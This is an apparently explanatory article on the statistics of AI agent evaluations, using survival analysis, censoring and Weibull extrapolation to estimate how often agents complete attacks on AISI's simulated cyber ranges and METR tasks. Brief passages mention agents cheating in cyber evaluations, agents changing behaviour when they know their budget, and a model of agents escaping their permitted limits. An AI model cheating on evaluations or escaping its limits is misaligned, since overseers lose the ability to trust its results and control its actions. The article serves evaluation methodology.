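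AISI has also built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In results AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all twelve runs, which gives an exact interval from 74% to 100% for its success rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the median run took about 15 hours and cost about $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost.

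### Runs with different caps

AISI gave only some models ten runs of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-5.3-Codex had ten runs up to 10 million and five up to 100 million. Two older models had no runs beyond 10 million.

Simple averages are hard to interpret when runs have different token caps. AISI's chart shows the average number of steps completed at each token count. For Opus 4.5, that average covers 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five after that. If those five happen to be ahead of the other ten, the curve jumps at 10 million tokens even though no agent has made any progress at that moment. AISI marks this point with a dashed line to warn readers.

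Counting completions has a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator makes 15 runs to estimate the probability of success within 100 million tokens. One run completes the attack within 10 million tokens, and the evaluator stops ten others at 10 million, as planned. The remaining four continue towards 100 million, and one of them completes the attack.

Counting all 15 runs equally gives two completions, or 13%. This estimate is too low because it treats the ten short runs as if they had continued to 100 million tokens without success. Using only the five runs with the higher cap gives two in five, or 40%, but ignores the evidence from the ten short runs about the first 10 million tokens.

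The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each run for as long as it lasted. It splits the time into stages and estimates the chance of getting through each one without the event. All 15 runs entered the first stage, up to 10 million tokens, and 14 got through it without the event. Four entered the second stage and three got through. The probability of getting through both stages is therefore (14/15) × (3/4) = 70%, and the estimated probability of success within 100 million tokens is

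1 - (14/15)(3/4) = 30%.

In general, let tⱼ be a time at which events occur, nⱼ the number of runs still under observation just before it, and dⱼ the number of events at that time. The estimate of the survival function is

S(t) = ∏ (1 - dⱼ/nⱼ), taken over all event times tⱼ up to t.

A censored run counts toward every nⱼ up to its cap and toward none after that. The method doesn't require the event times to follow a particular distribution, such as a Weibull, but it does assume that the ten runs stopped at 10 million tokens would have continued much like the four that ran past that point.

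The estimate of 30% is much less certain than one would expect from fifteen runs. Greenwood's formula approximates the variance of the logarithm of S(t) by summing dⱼ/(nⱼ(nⱼ - dⱼ)) over the events, which gives 1/(15 × 14) + 1/(4 × 3), or 0.005 + 0.083. About 95% of this variance comes from the second stage, which had only four runs. An approximate 95% interval for the probability of success is 7% to 84%, wider than the interval for three completions in ten full-length runs.

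The short runs are much more useful for early events. If none of the 15 runs had succeeded within 10 million tokens, the 95% upper bound on the probability of success that early would be 18%, compared with 45% from the five long runs alone. The ten short runs together could use at most 100 million tokens, the limit for a single long run.

Combining runs in this way also requires the agent to behave the same in its first 10 million tokens under either cap. An agent that knows it has only 10 million may take risks that it would otherwise put off. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) makes the general point that results remain valid for the budget used in the test but may not carry over to another if the agent knows its budget. Evaluators should therefore report whether they told the agent its budget.

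When all runs have the same cap, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is the same as the plain success curve, which is the share of runs that have succeeded by each token count. Take ten runs with three completions at different times before the cap. After each completion one fewer run is left, so the fractions cancel:

(9/10) × (8/9) × (7/8) = 7/10.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the probability of success by the cap is 30%, the same as the fraction of runs that succeeded. The estimate is zero at any token count below the first completion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI had tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Kaplan-Meier therefore estimates a zero probability of success within 5 million tokens for all of them, but the exact upper bound for a model with ten runs is still 26%.

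### How success grows with the budget

In June 2026, AISI published a broader study of how success depends on the number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve models and seven benchmarks, though only two models took all seven. Inference compute is the computing a model does while it works on a task, measured here in tokens. In the main experiment, six models attempted tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. An agent could revise and resubmit its answer, up to a limit of 999 submissions. When its record of the work became too long, it continued from a summary. Each model made five runs per task without being told whether its answers were correct, and five more with that feedback.

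They added results from two existing AISI cyber evaluations, also with five runs per task: a set of 71 short security tasks capped at 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, with its usual cap of 100 million. For each benchmark, they plotted the success curve and compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at their own cap.

| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Cap in the study | Average gain in points |
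|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains vary between models as well as between benchmarks. FrontierMath scores rose by an average of 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points either way, and the study used only twelve of its problems. A gain may also be small because the usual budget was already large. TerminalBench scores rose little between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, but AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget hundreds of times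 larger than usual, so more tokens do not help on every task.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve was still rising at the cap. They took the gain between half the cap and the full cap, converted it into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and called the curve flat if the result was below one percentage point. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the short security tasks, all six on TerminalBench, and three of five on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low number of steps and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high number.

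This is a strict test of flatness on The Last Ones. If one of five runs gains one of the 32 steps in the second half of its budget, the average score rises by 0.6 percentage points, or about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is enough to count as rising. A flat curve therefore means that no run gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Any of these Mythos Preview runs that completed the attack must have done so between 30 and 50 million tokens, since AISI saw no completions below 30 million. The other runs seem to have been stuck, and some might never have finished at any budget, a possibility that a plain Weibull model leaves out.

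AISI found that the first checkpoint's average, by contrast, was still rising at 100 million tokens, and expected it to improve further with a larger budget. Its three completions in ten runs give an estimated 30% chance of success within 100 million tokens, but its chance with 200 million is probably higher.

A low score under a tight token cap can therefore understate what a model can do. With a cap of 10 million tokens, every model would have scored zero on The Last Ones, including one that completes it in six of ten runs at 100 million. In AISI's set of short security tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and on all six when AISI removed the cap. About 8% of the tasks in the set were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI and the security company Irregular had already found in March 2026 that recent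 models make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on cyber tasks.

Tight caps affect long tasks the most. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it with the time a skilled human would need. The token count grows roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. When evaluators apply the same cap to all tasks, agents run out of tokens on the longest ones first, and models look unable to do long tasks at all.

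But the same low score fairly measures the chance of success for someone who can afford only that budget. McFadyen and colleagues note that the low end of the curve is informative about misuse by people with few resources. Ten runs of 5 million tokens are as informative about attacks within that budget as ten runs of 100 million, unless the evaluator assumes a relationship between the two ends of the curve. They are also much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, the 150 billion tokens needed to show a success rate below 1 in 10,000 within 5 million tokens would cost about $128,000 for the Anthropic models and $1,800 for DeepSeek. The tokens are therefore affordable for some models, but an evaluator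 would still have to set up the simulated network 30,000 times.

Even then, the result would hold only for the software around the model and the instructions that the evaluator used. A confidence bound accounts for chance variation between runs but not for an attacker having better tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's warning that better software, or a person steering the agent, could improve on its Zero Energy results. Such improvements might also let the agent succeed with fewer tokens.

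### Runs that end for other reasons

The unfinished runs discussed so far all stopped at a cap fixed in advance. A run can also end early because the agent gives up, the software crashes, or an evaluator halts a run that looks hopeless. How to count such a run depends on why it ended.

In an invented example, ten runs have a cap of 100 million tokens. Four end at 40 million without success, three complete the attack at 60, 70 and 80 million, and three reach the cap without completing it. If the evaluator had planned from the start to stop the first four at 40 million, they are ordinary censored runs. Six runs remained just before the first completion, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the probability of success by the cap is 1 - (5/6)(4/5)(3/4) = 50%. The estimate would be the same if a power cut unrelated to the agent's progress had ended those four runs.

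If the agent gave up in those four runs, they could never have succeeded, and the right estimate is three in ten, or 30%. If the evaluator halted them because they looked hopeless, some might have succeeded, but probably at a lower rate than the runs left alone. The estimate should then be between 30% and 50%. Statisticians call such censoring informative, because a run's stopping is evidence about when it would have succeeded. The stopping times alone aren't enough to determine where in that range the true probability falls. The evaluator could find out by letting a random sample of hopeless-looking runs continue to the cap.

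In this example, the stops do not affect the direct count of successes within 5 million tokens, but they affect a fitted Weibull distribution because its shape and scale depend on all the runs. A mistake about runs that ended at 40 million tokens can therefore change an estimate for 5 million.

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ended unproductive runs automatically by stopping a run when a second language model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Their success curves count such a run as unsuccessful at every larger budget, which is correct for an agent that always works under this rule. For an agent without the rule, the curves could be slightly too low, because a repetitive run might eventually have produced a new answer. Treating those runs as censored would probably make the curves too high, since agents that repeat themselves are likely to be doing worse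 than the rest.

An evaluator who decides during the study how many runs to make can also bias the estimate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a program that ends repeated runs once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials, the program saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs. AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, and the program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so an evaluator who stops after ten failures will often miss that the model can succeed.

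Leaving out unfinished runs is another risk. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all eleven completed attempts on Zero Energy. This gives an exact lower limit of 72% on its success rate. If a twelfth attempt ended because the agent got stuck, counting it as a failure would lower the limit to 62%. The effect is modest for a model that nearly always succeeds, but for one that rarely does, excluding runs that ended badly could remove most of the data.

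Arkhangelskiy (2026) separated these cases in *PhAIL*, a robotics study that timed how long AI-controlled robot arms took to move objects from one bin to another. He treated an attempt as censored if the robot was still working at the time limit. If the robot had lost the object outside its workspace or its actions had triggered a safety stop, he set the time of success to infinity. These failed attempts stay in the Kaplan-Meier calculation but never count as successes, so the estimated probability of success levels off below 100%. The gap is the share of attempts that ended in an unrecoverable failure.

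Recognizing that a software agent can no longer recover is harder than seeing that a robot has dropped an object out of reach. AISI notes that a record of progress alone does not show whether an agent stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. An agent may also reach the goal by cheating, in which case the run does not show whether or when it would have succeeded legitimately. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

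Endings that prevent the event from happening are called competing risks. Bouke applies the idea to AI agents that act beyond their permitted limits. In his model, an agent makes a series of attempts, and each attempt can end the run in authorised completion, in a safe stop or in an escape from the agent's limits. If none of these happens, the agent tries again until it reaches its budget. Let eₜ be the probability of escape at attempt t for a run that has lasted until then, and hₜ the probability that the run ends at that attempt in any way. The probability of an escape within K attempts is

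F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 - h₁) + e₃(1 - h₁)(1 - h₂) + ... up to attempt K.

Each term is the chance that the run is still going at a given attempt multiplied by the chance that it escapes on that attempt. The Aalen-Johansen estimator replaces these probabilities with observed shares, much as Kaplan-Meier does for a single kind of event. In the invented example with four runs that gave up, it gives 30%, the same as the plain count.

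Agents with the same escape rate at one budget can have very different chances of escaping early. In Bouke's example, an agent with a 1% chance of escape and a 1% chance of completion at each attempt has a 9% chance of escaping within ten attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of escape and a 50% chance of stopping safely at each attempt also has a 9% chance of escaping within ten. An evaluator who reports only the rate after ten attempts would miss that the second agent is five times as likely to escape on the first attempt.

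To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to record when and how each run ended. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 79 of them, the evaluators merged runs that ran out of budget with runs that failed. None reported everything needed to estimate his full model, but many questions require less. The full model needs, for example, separate records of the attempts that a barrier blocked and those it let through. Evaluators may also have records that they did not publish. Merging the two outcomes is a bigger problem for estimating when an event occurs, because it hides which runs were censored.

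The token count at which each run of The Last Ones ended, and the reason it ended, would be enough to fit a survival model to the time of completion. AISI's April chart instead gives each model's average number of steps and the range from the slowest run to the fastest. It shows when the fastest run of Mythos Preview completed the attack, but not when the model's other two successful runs did.

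## Ten runs analysed under different assumed shapes

This example uses invented completion times because AISI's are not available. Suppose three of ten runs complete an attack, at 40, 60 and 85 million tokens, and the other seven stop at the cap of 100 million. An evaluator wants to estimate F(5 million), the probability that an attack succeeds within 5 million tokens, using a Weibull model with an assumed shape k.

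### Four shapes and four answers

The arithmetic is easiest with the cap as the unit of tokens. The event times are then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.85, each censored run counts as 1, and 5 million tokens is 0.05. The total running time on the transformed clock is

V = 7 + 0.4^k + 0.6^k + 0.85^k.

With three events, the fixed-shape estimate of λ^k is V/3, so the estimated probability is

F(5 million) = 1 - exp(-0.05^k × 3/V).

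With k = 2, for example, V is 8.24 and the exponent is 0.0025 × 3/8.24, or 0.00091. For the 95% upper bound, 7.75 replaces the 3. This is half the chi-square value for three events in a test that stops at a set time.

| Assumed shape k | Estimated chance within 5 million tokens | 95% upper bound | Estimated chance by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.2% | 13% | 28% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 4.3% | 29% |
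| 2 | 0.091% | 0.23% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.0048% | 0.012% | 32% |

At the cap, where there are data, all four models give an attack a chance of success near the observed 30%. Their estimates of the chance of success within 5 million tokens differ by a factor of about 1,100, from one in 19 if k = 0.6 to one in 21,000 if k = 3.

The upper bound is about 2.6 times the estimate for every shape, so it covers very little of the disagreement between shapes. An evaluator who assumes k = 3 and calculates correctly can report with 95% confidence that at most 0.012% of attacks succeed within 5 million tokens. Another who also calculates correctly but assumes k = 2 gets a best estimate seven times higher than that bound.

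With a fixed shape, the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of events and hardly at all on their times. If the three attacks had succeeded at 10, 15 and 20 million tokens, the estimate for k = 2 would have risen only from 0.091% to 0.11%, because the seven runs that reached the cap contribute most of V in either case. Three successes that early would be a good reason to doubt k = 2, but the fixed-shape calculation would not reveal the problem.

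### How little the event times say about the shape

The evaluator could also estimate k from the ten runs. The likelihood is highest at k = 2.1, where F(5 million) is 0.07%. But other shapes also fit reasonably well. The data are 78% as likely under k = 3 as under k = 2.1, 49% as likely under k = 1 and 18% as likely under k = 0.6.

A 95% likelihood interval contains every shape under which the data are at least 15% as likely as under the best-fitting shape. For the ten runs, it extends from 0.55 to 5.2, which includes all four shapes in the table. F(5 million) is 6% at the lower end of the interval and 7 in 100 million at the upper end.

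A constant hazard rate (k = 1) is still plausible even though no attack succeeded in the first 39 million tokens. At a constant rate, successes before the cap are spread almost evenly between zero and the cap. Three success times drawn uniformly from that range would have a product at least as large as that of 40, 60 and 85 million about one time in five. The three late successes are therefore weak evidence that the hazard rate rises.

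The shape is just as uncertain in real data with three events. For 1,940 missile motors with three launch failures, Gotwalt and colleagues give a 95% likelihood interval for k from 3.0 to 15.5. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets at random from the original units, with replacement, gave them an interval from 1 to 10,000, probably because many of the new data sets contained one failure or none. They recommend instead giving every unit a random fractional weight, which keeps all three failures in every data set and gave an interval from 2.8 to 22.9. The ordinary bootstrap would have the same problem with the ten attack runs, because 15% of the resampled data sets would contain at most one success.

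The event times are also weak evidence of whether the distribution is a Weibull. A lognormal distribution fits the ten runs slightly better than the best Weibull, making the data 1.2 times as likely, and gives the same 31% chance of success by the cap. But its estimate of F(5 million) is 4 in a million, 160 times lower than the best Weibull's. Makalic and Schmidt tested how well statistical criteria can tell the two distributions apart. With 25 observations, three quarters of them censored, the widely used Bayesian information criterion picked the right distribution 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their own method was right 69% of the time, and both would be less accurate with only ten runs.

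### Estimated shapes are usually too high

Maximum likelihood overestimates k on average when there are few events, and a k that is too high makes the estimated chance of an early event too low. With n uncensored observations, the average estimate exceeds the true k by about 1.38 × k/n (Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal, 2025, *A Revisit to Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Weibull Model Parameters*). For ten observations that is 14%, close to the 17% that Makalic and Schmidt found by simulation.

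Censoring makes the bias larger, because the number of events matters more than the number of runs. When only a small share of runs reach the event, the seven or more runs at the cap dominate V, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is close to

k ≈ r / Σ ln(cap/tᵢ),

where r is the number of events and the sum is over their times. For the ten runs this gives 3/1.59, or 1.9, not far from the exact 2.1. The formula makes the bias easy to work out. Among events that occur before the cap, (t/cap)^k is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so k × ln(cap/t) is an exponential variable with mean 1. The sum of r such variables is in the denominator, and the average of the estimate is r/(r - 1) times the true k. It is therefore about 11% too high with ten events, 25% with five and 50% with three.

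The shape estimates have a long upper tail that their average doesn't show. With three events, the estimated shape is more than twice the true shape 19% of the time and less than half of it only 6% of the time. Mistaking a true shape of k = 1 for k = 2 makes the estimated probability at 5 million tokens about 18 times too low.

Makalic and Schmidt describe Yang and Xie's correction, which replaces r with r - 1 in one term of the equation for k. Applied to the ten runs, it lowers the estimated shape from 2.1 to 1.5 and raises F(5 million) from 0.07% to 0.45%. In Makalic and Schmidt's simulations, the correction removed nearly all of the bias. The corrected estimate is more sensible, but the ten runs are still compatible with shapes above and below 1.

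### When a fixed shape gives the wrong answer

Suppose the evaluator chooses k = 3, because a successful attack normally needs several steps, and reports an estimate of 0.0048% with an upper bound of 0.012%. Several things could make these figures wrong, even if k = 3 is right for an ordinary run.

**A hidden shortcut.** Suppose the agent finds a shortcut in 2% of runs, perhaps by guessing an administrator's password. In those runs, the time to success follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 million tokens, while the other 98% follow the Weibull with k = 3. About 92% of the shortcut runs succeed within 5 million tokens, so the true probability is 0.02 × 0.92, or about 1.8%. This is about 390 times the estimate and 150 times the upper bound.

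Ten runs would probably not reveal the mistake, because in 82% of such evaluations no run finds the shortcut. The evaluator could instead do 162 runs of 5 million tokens each, with a 95% chance of at least one early success. This would take fewer tokens than the 885 million that the ten runs used.

**Runs of unequal difficulty.** Runs can differ in difficulty if the evaluator varies the network between them, or if an agent's first few choices make the rest of the attack easier or harder. The easy runs finish first, so the group's hazard rate falls, or at least rises more slowly than the rate within each run.

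In another invented case, every run has k = 3, but a tenth of the runs are easy, with a scale of 50 million tokens. The rest are hard enough that 30% of all runs succeed by the cap. The true chance of success within 5 million tokens is 0.013%. A single Weibull with k = 3 and the same 30% gives 0.0045%, about a third of the true figure, because it doesn't separately model the easy runs, which produce most of the early successes.

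Estimating the shape from the whole group also gives a wrong answer. Between 50 and 100 million tokens, the successes in this case resemble those from a Weibull with k = 1.9. Extending that slope to 5 million gives 0.12%, nine times too high, because among the easiest runs the chance of success still falls in proportion to the cube of the budget. The evaluator therefore has to know whether a shape describes a single run or a mixture of runs, because here a shape for single runs leads to an underestimate and a shape fitted to the mixture near the cap leads to an overestimate.

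**Some runs may never finish**, however large the budget, because the agent gets irrecoverably stuck. If only 40% of runs can ever succeed and 30% have done so by the cap, then three quarters of the runs that can succeed have finished by then. Those runs must be faster than the usual model, which assumes no stuck runs, implies. With k = 3, the chance of success within 5 million tokens is 0.0069%, and the usual model's estimate of 0.0045% is about a third too low. The usual model also greatly overestimates success at large budgets, since it predicts that every run will eventually succeed.

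If the evaluator estimates k, however, stuck runs can cause an error in the other direction, because the fit counts them as very slow runs, which lowers the estimated k. In the extreme case, only the three successful runs could ever have succeeded. The best-fitting k for those three runs alone is 3.8. Multiplying F(5 million) from that fit by 30%, the share of runs that can succeed, gives an overall probability of 0.0015%, compared with 0.07% from the ordinary fit to all ten runs.

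**A minimum possible time.** Some attacks may be impossible below a certain number of tokens. Engineers add such a minimum to the Weibull by replacing t with t - t₀, where t₀ is the earliest time the event can occur. If no attack can succeed in under 30 million tokens, the true F(5 million) is zero, and every figure in the table is too high.

Assuming a minimum time also changes the apparent shape. Subtracting 30 million tokens from every time lowers the best-fitting k for the ten runs from 2.1 to 1.1. The runs are therefore compatible with an agent that needs 30 million tokens to prepare and then has an almost constant chance of success. This description fits slightly better than the ordinary Weibull, but the improvement is too small to be evidence for a minimum.

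Claiming a minimum is risky because it treats unlikely outcomes as impossible. *Estimation of lower tail quantiles of Weibull probability distributions for lumber strength* (1998) calls it "rather troubling" that a fitted minimum strength implies no piece of wood will ever be weaker. Some engineers have gone back to the ordinary Weibull for this reason, even though it does not always fit the whole range of strengths well. For an AI agent, the only certain minimum may be the number of tokens needed to write the commands for the shortest route, which is probably far below 5 million.

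All of the bounds assume that the runs are independent draws. Suppose a quarter of possible network configurations contain a weakness that leads to an early success, and the evaluator attacks a single configuration ten times. There is a 75% chance that this configuration lacks the weakness, in which case none of the ten runs can reveal it. If the evaluator drew a new configuration for each run, the chance that all ten lacked the weakness would be about 6%.

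The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on which configuration the evaluator drew. In either case the bound is too narrow, because ten related runs contain less information than ten independent ones. Adding more runs on the same configuration would not help.

When an evaluator borrows the shape k from an earlier model, both the estimation error in that k and any real difference between the models affect the new estimate. If the borrowed shape is 3 and the right one is 2, the estimate at 5 million tokens is 19 times too low. A borrowed shape that is too low by the same amount makes the estimate about 19 times too high.

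An underestimate is more likely when the borrowed shape was estimated from only a few events. With three successes from the earlier model and a true shape of 2, the estimated shape would average about 3.

### Reporting a range of shapes

The simplest remedy is to report the estimate for every shape that the evaluator considers plausible, as in the table. A more useful report shows which shapes would change the decision that depends on the result. If only a probability above 10% would be a concern, every k from 1 upwards leads to the same decision, because the upper bound is 4.3% at k = 1 and falls as k rises. If the limit is 1%, the bound is below it only when k is at least 1.5, and if the limit is 0.1%, only when k is at least 2.3. For the 0.1% limit, the evaluator can then discuss whether k is above 2.3, which is easier than discussing whether 2 or 3 is the best value.

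Assuming only that the hazard rate never falls gives a similar bound. Three successes in ten runs give an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 61% on the chance of success by the cap, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.93. Under this assumption, the cumulative hazard at 5 million is at most a twentieth of that, or 0.047, so F(5 million) is at most 4.6%, slightly above the 4.3% for k = 1.

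The range of estimates from different shapes can still exclude the true probability, because no single shape describes a mixture. If the agent found the shortcut in 10% of runs instead of 2%, the chance of success within 5 million tokens would be 9.2%, higher than every estimate in the table. An evaluator would still have a 35% chance of seeing no shortcut in ten runs.

### Giving each shape a probability

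A prior distribution for k combines the plausible shapes into one answer. Equal weights on the four shapes in the table give an average of 1.8% for F(5 million). The two lowest shapes contribute 99% of that average.

Unlike a plain average, a full Bayesian analysis uses the evidence from the ten runs about the shape. It multiplies each shape's weight by the likelihood of the data under that shape. With a vague prior on the cumulative hazard at the cap, the weights become 7% for k = 0.6, 20% for k = 1, 41% for k = 2 and 32% for k = 3. The estimate falls to 0.76%, with a 95% upper limit of about 4%. The shapes k = 0.6 and k = 1 now have only 27% of the weight, but they account for 95% of the estimate.

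The estimate also depends on which quantity is given the vague prior. If the evaluator is vague about λ instead of the cumulative hazard at the cap, the estimate is 1.6%, twice as high, although the shapes start with equal weights in both cases. Tian and colleagues warn that priors intended to be uninformative can strongly influence the result when there are few failures. With fewer than three failures, they find that such priors give either no valid result or a badly behaved one. The three successes in these ten runs, which correspond to failures in their terms, only just meet that minimum.

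Makalic and Schmidt use a continuous prior for k, with a density proportional to 1/(1 + k²), which makes a falling and a rising hazard rate equally probable. Combined with the vague prior on the cumulative hazard, it gives an estimate of about 1.1% for the ten runs. Values of k below 1 have only 19% of the posterior probability but contribute three quarters of the estimate.

*A principled distance-based prior for the shape of the Weibull model* (2020) proposes a prior that favours shapes near 1, which keeps the model close to a constant hazard rate unless the data contain evidence against it. For the ten runs, this would lower the shape from 2.1 and raise the estimated probability of an early success, which is the cautious direction. If the true k were well below 1, the same prior would tend to make that probability too low. *Estimation of Weibull Shape Parameter by Shrinkage Towards an Interval*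 proposes moving the estimate of k towards a range that the analyst guesses beforehand, a compromise between fixing k and estimating it freely.

Erto and Giorgio (2013), in *A note on using Bayes priors for Weibull distribution*, interpret a prior as a sample of imaginary data. In their method, an engineer gives a range for the shape and a range for the time that a stated share of units should survive. The interpretation is a useful check for an AI evaluation because a prior concentrated near k = 3 is equivalent to claiming to have seen a number of earlier events. If that number is much larger than three, the prior will outweigh the actual runs.

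Tian and colleagues show how much a well-founded prior can help. For the bearing cages with six failures, they gave k a 99% probability of being between 1.5 and 3. This narrowed the 95% interval for the share of cages failing by 8,000 hours from 3%–99.99% to 15%–92%, which was enough to show that the cages would miss their target of less than 10%. For the missile motors, they gave k a 99% probability of being between 1 and 5. The estimate of k fell from 8.1 to a more believable 3.4, and the upper end of the interval for failure by 20 years fell from 98% to 16%.

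They had a known wear mechanism to justify these ranges, but an evaluator studying a new AI agent usually has nothing comparable. Even experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so Tian and colleagues suggest asking for a range the expert is 99% sure of and treating it as a 95% range.

### Fitting only the early events

If the Weibull is only a rough description of the whole distribution, a curve that fits the middle well may fit the lower tail badly. In *Using artificial censoring to improve extreme tail quantile estimates*, Liu, Salibián‐Barrera and colleagues (2018) reduced the influence of late events on the fit by treating them as censored, even though their times were known. To estimate the time by which 5% of events have happened, for example, an analyst might censor everything above the 10th percentile. The fitted curve then has to match only the early events. They also developed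 a way to choose the cut-off from the data and found that it compared favourably with the best possible choice.

The method needs many early events, which the ten runs don't have. The table shows what happens if the evaluator re-estimates both parameters as if the runs had stopped sooner.

| Cut-off in tokens | Events kept | Best-fitting k | Estimated chance within 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
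| 100 million | 3 | 2.1 | 0.07% |
| 70 million | 2 | 3.0 | 0.008% |
| 50 million | 1 | 4.7 | 0.0002% |

Changing the cut-off from 100 to 50 million tokens lowers the estimate by a factor of about 300. The drop comes from fitting a shape to a single event shortly before the cut-off, and is not new evidence about the lower tail. With 200 runs, a cut-off at the 10th percentile would leave 20 events, and the method could correct a curve that fits late successes well and early ones badly. But it would still extrapolate from the earliest observed events to 5 million tokens, so it would not detect a shortcut that no run had found.

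### The bound without a shape

An evaluator who cannot defend any assumption about k can use only the model-free bound of 26%. This is twice the upper bound for k = 0.6 and about 2,100 times the upper bound for k = 3.

The model-free bound of 26% stays valid when there are shortcuts, easy and hard runs, stuck runs or a minimum time, because it uses only the count of early successes. It requires independent runs, so repeated attacks on a single configuration would weaken it too. It also rules out very little. In the case with a 2% shortcut, the true probability was 1.8%. The bound for k = 3 was 150 times too low. The model-free bound was correct, but it was fourteen times the true value.

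## AI agents on short tasks: how long a task can be done 99% of the time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has more than a thousand runs for each AI model it measures, compared with AISI's ten. METR's runs are enough to fit a two-parameter curve, but not to show how often an agent fails at tasks that are easy for it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that they predict the agent will complete half the time. METR estimates this horizon at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Using an agent's work without checking it requires a much higher success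 rate, such as 99%, and the 99% horizon is far more uncertain.

### Successes and failures as survival data

METR's task suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR measured this time by paying skilled people to do the task and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the other 29% of tasks have a time assigned by an expert. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

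These results can be treated as survival data, with human time as the clock and failure as the event. In this framing, each run has a failure point, which is the amount of work, measured in human time, that the agent completes before making a fatal mistake. The exact failure point is never observed, only whether it falls before or after the length of the task. If the agent succeeds at a 30-minute task, its failure point is beyond 30 minutes and the run is right-censored, while if it fails, the failure point is before 30 minutes and the run is left-censored.

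With S(t) as the probability of success at a task of length t, a success contributes S(t) to the likelihood and a failure contributes 1 - S(t). If sᵢ = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

L = ∏ S(tᵢ)^sᵢ × (1 - S(tᵢ))^(1-sᵢ).

METR maximises this likelihood but gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The 99% horizon is the t at which S(t) = 0.99, or F(t) = 0.01, so it lies in the lower tail of the distribution of failure points.

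METR never scores an agent partway through a task, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. A hazard rate that falls with task length means that success declines more slowly than a constant rate would imply. It does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as a run goes on.

### Three curves for the same data

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate, which is a Weibull with k fixed at 1. His reasoning is that a long task consists of many steps, that an agent must get through all of them, and that each minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for success probability p is

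Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For p = 0.99, the formula gives a horizon of about a seventieth of T₅₀. Ord compared the formula with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, while the formula gives 0.32. He considered this close enough given the noise in the data, though a Weibull curve through both points would have a k of about 0.8.

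In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull whose shape was free to vary. The formula for the horizon becomes

Tₚ = T₅₀ × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k).

METR itself uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, also called a log-logistic:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so Tₚ = h × (1/p - 1)^(1/β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

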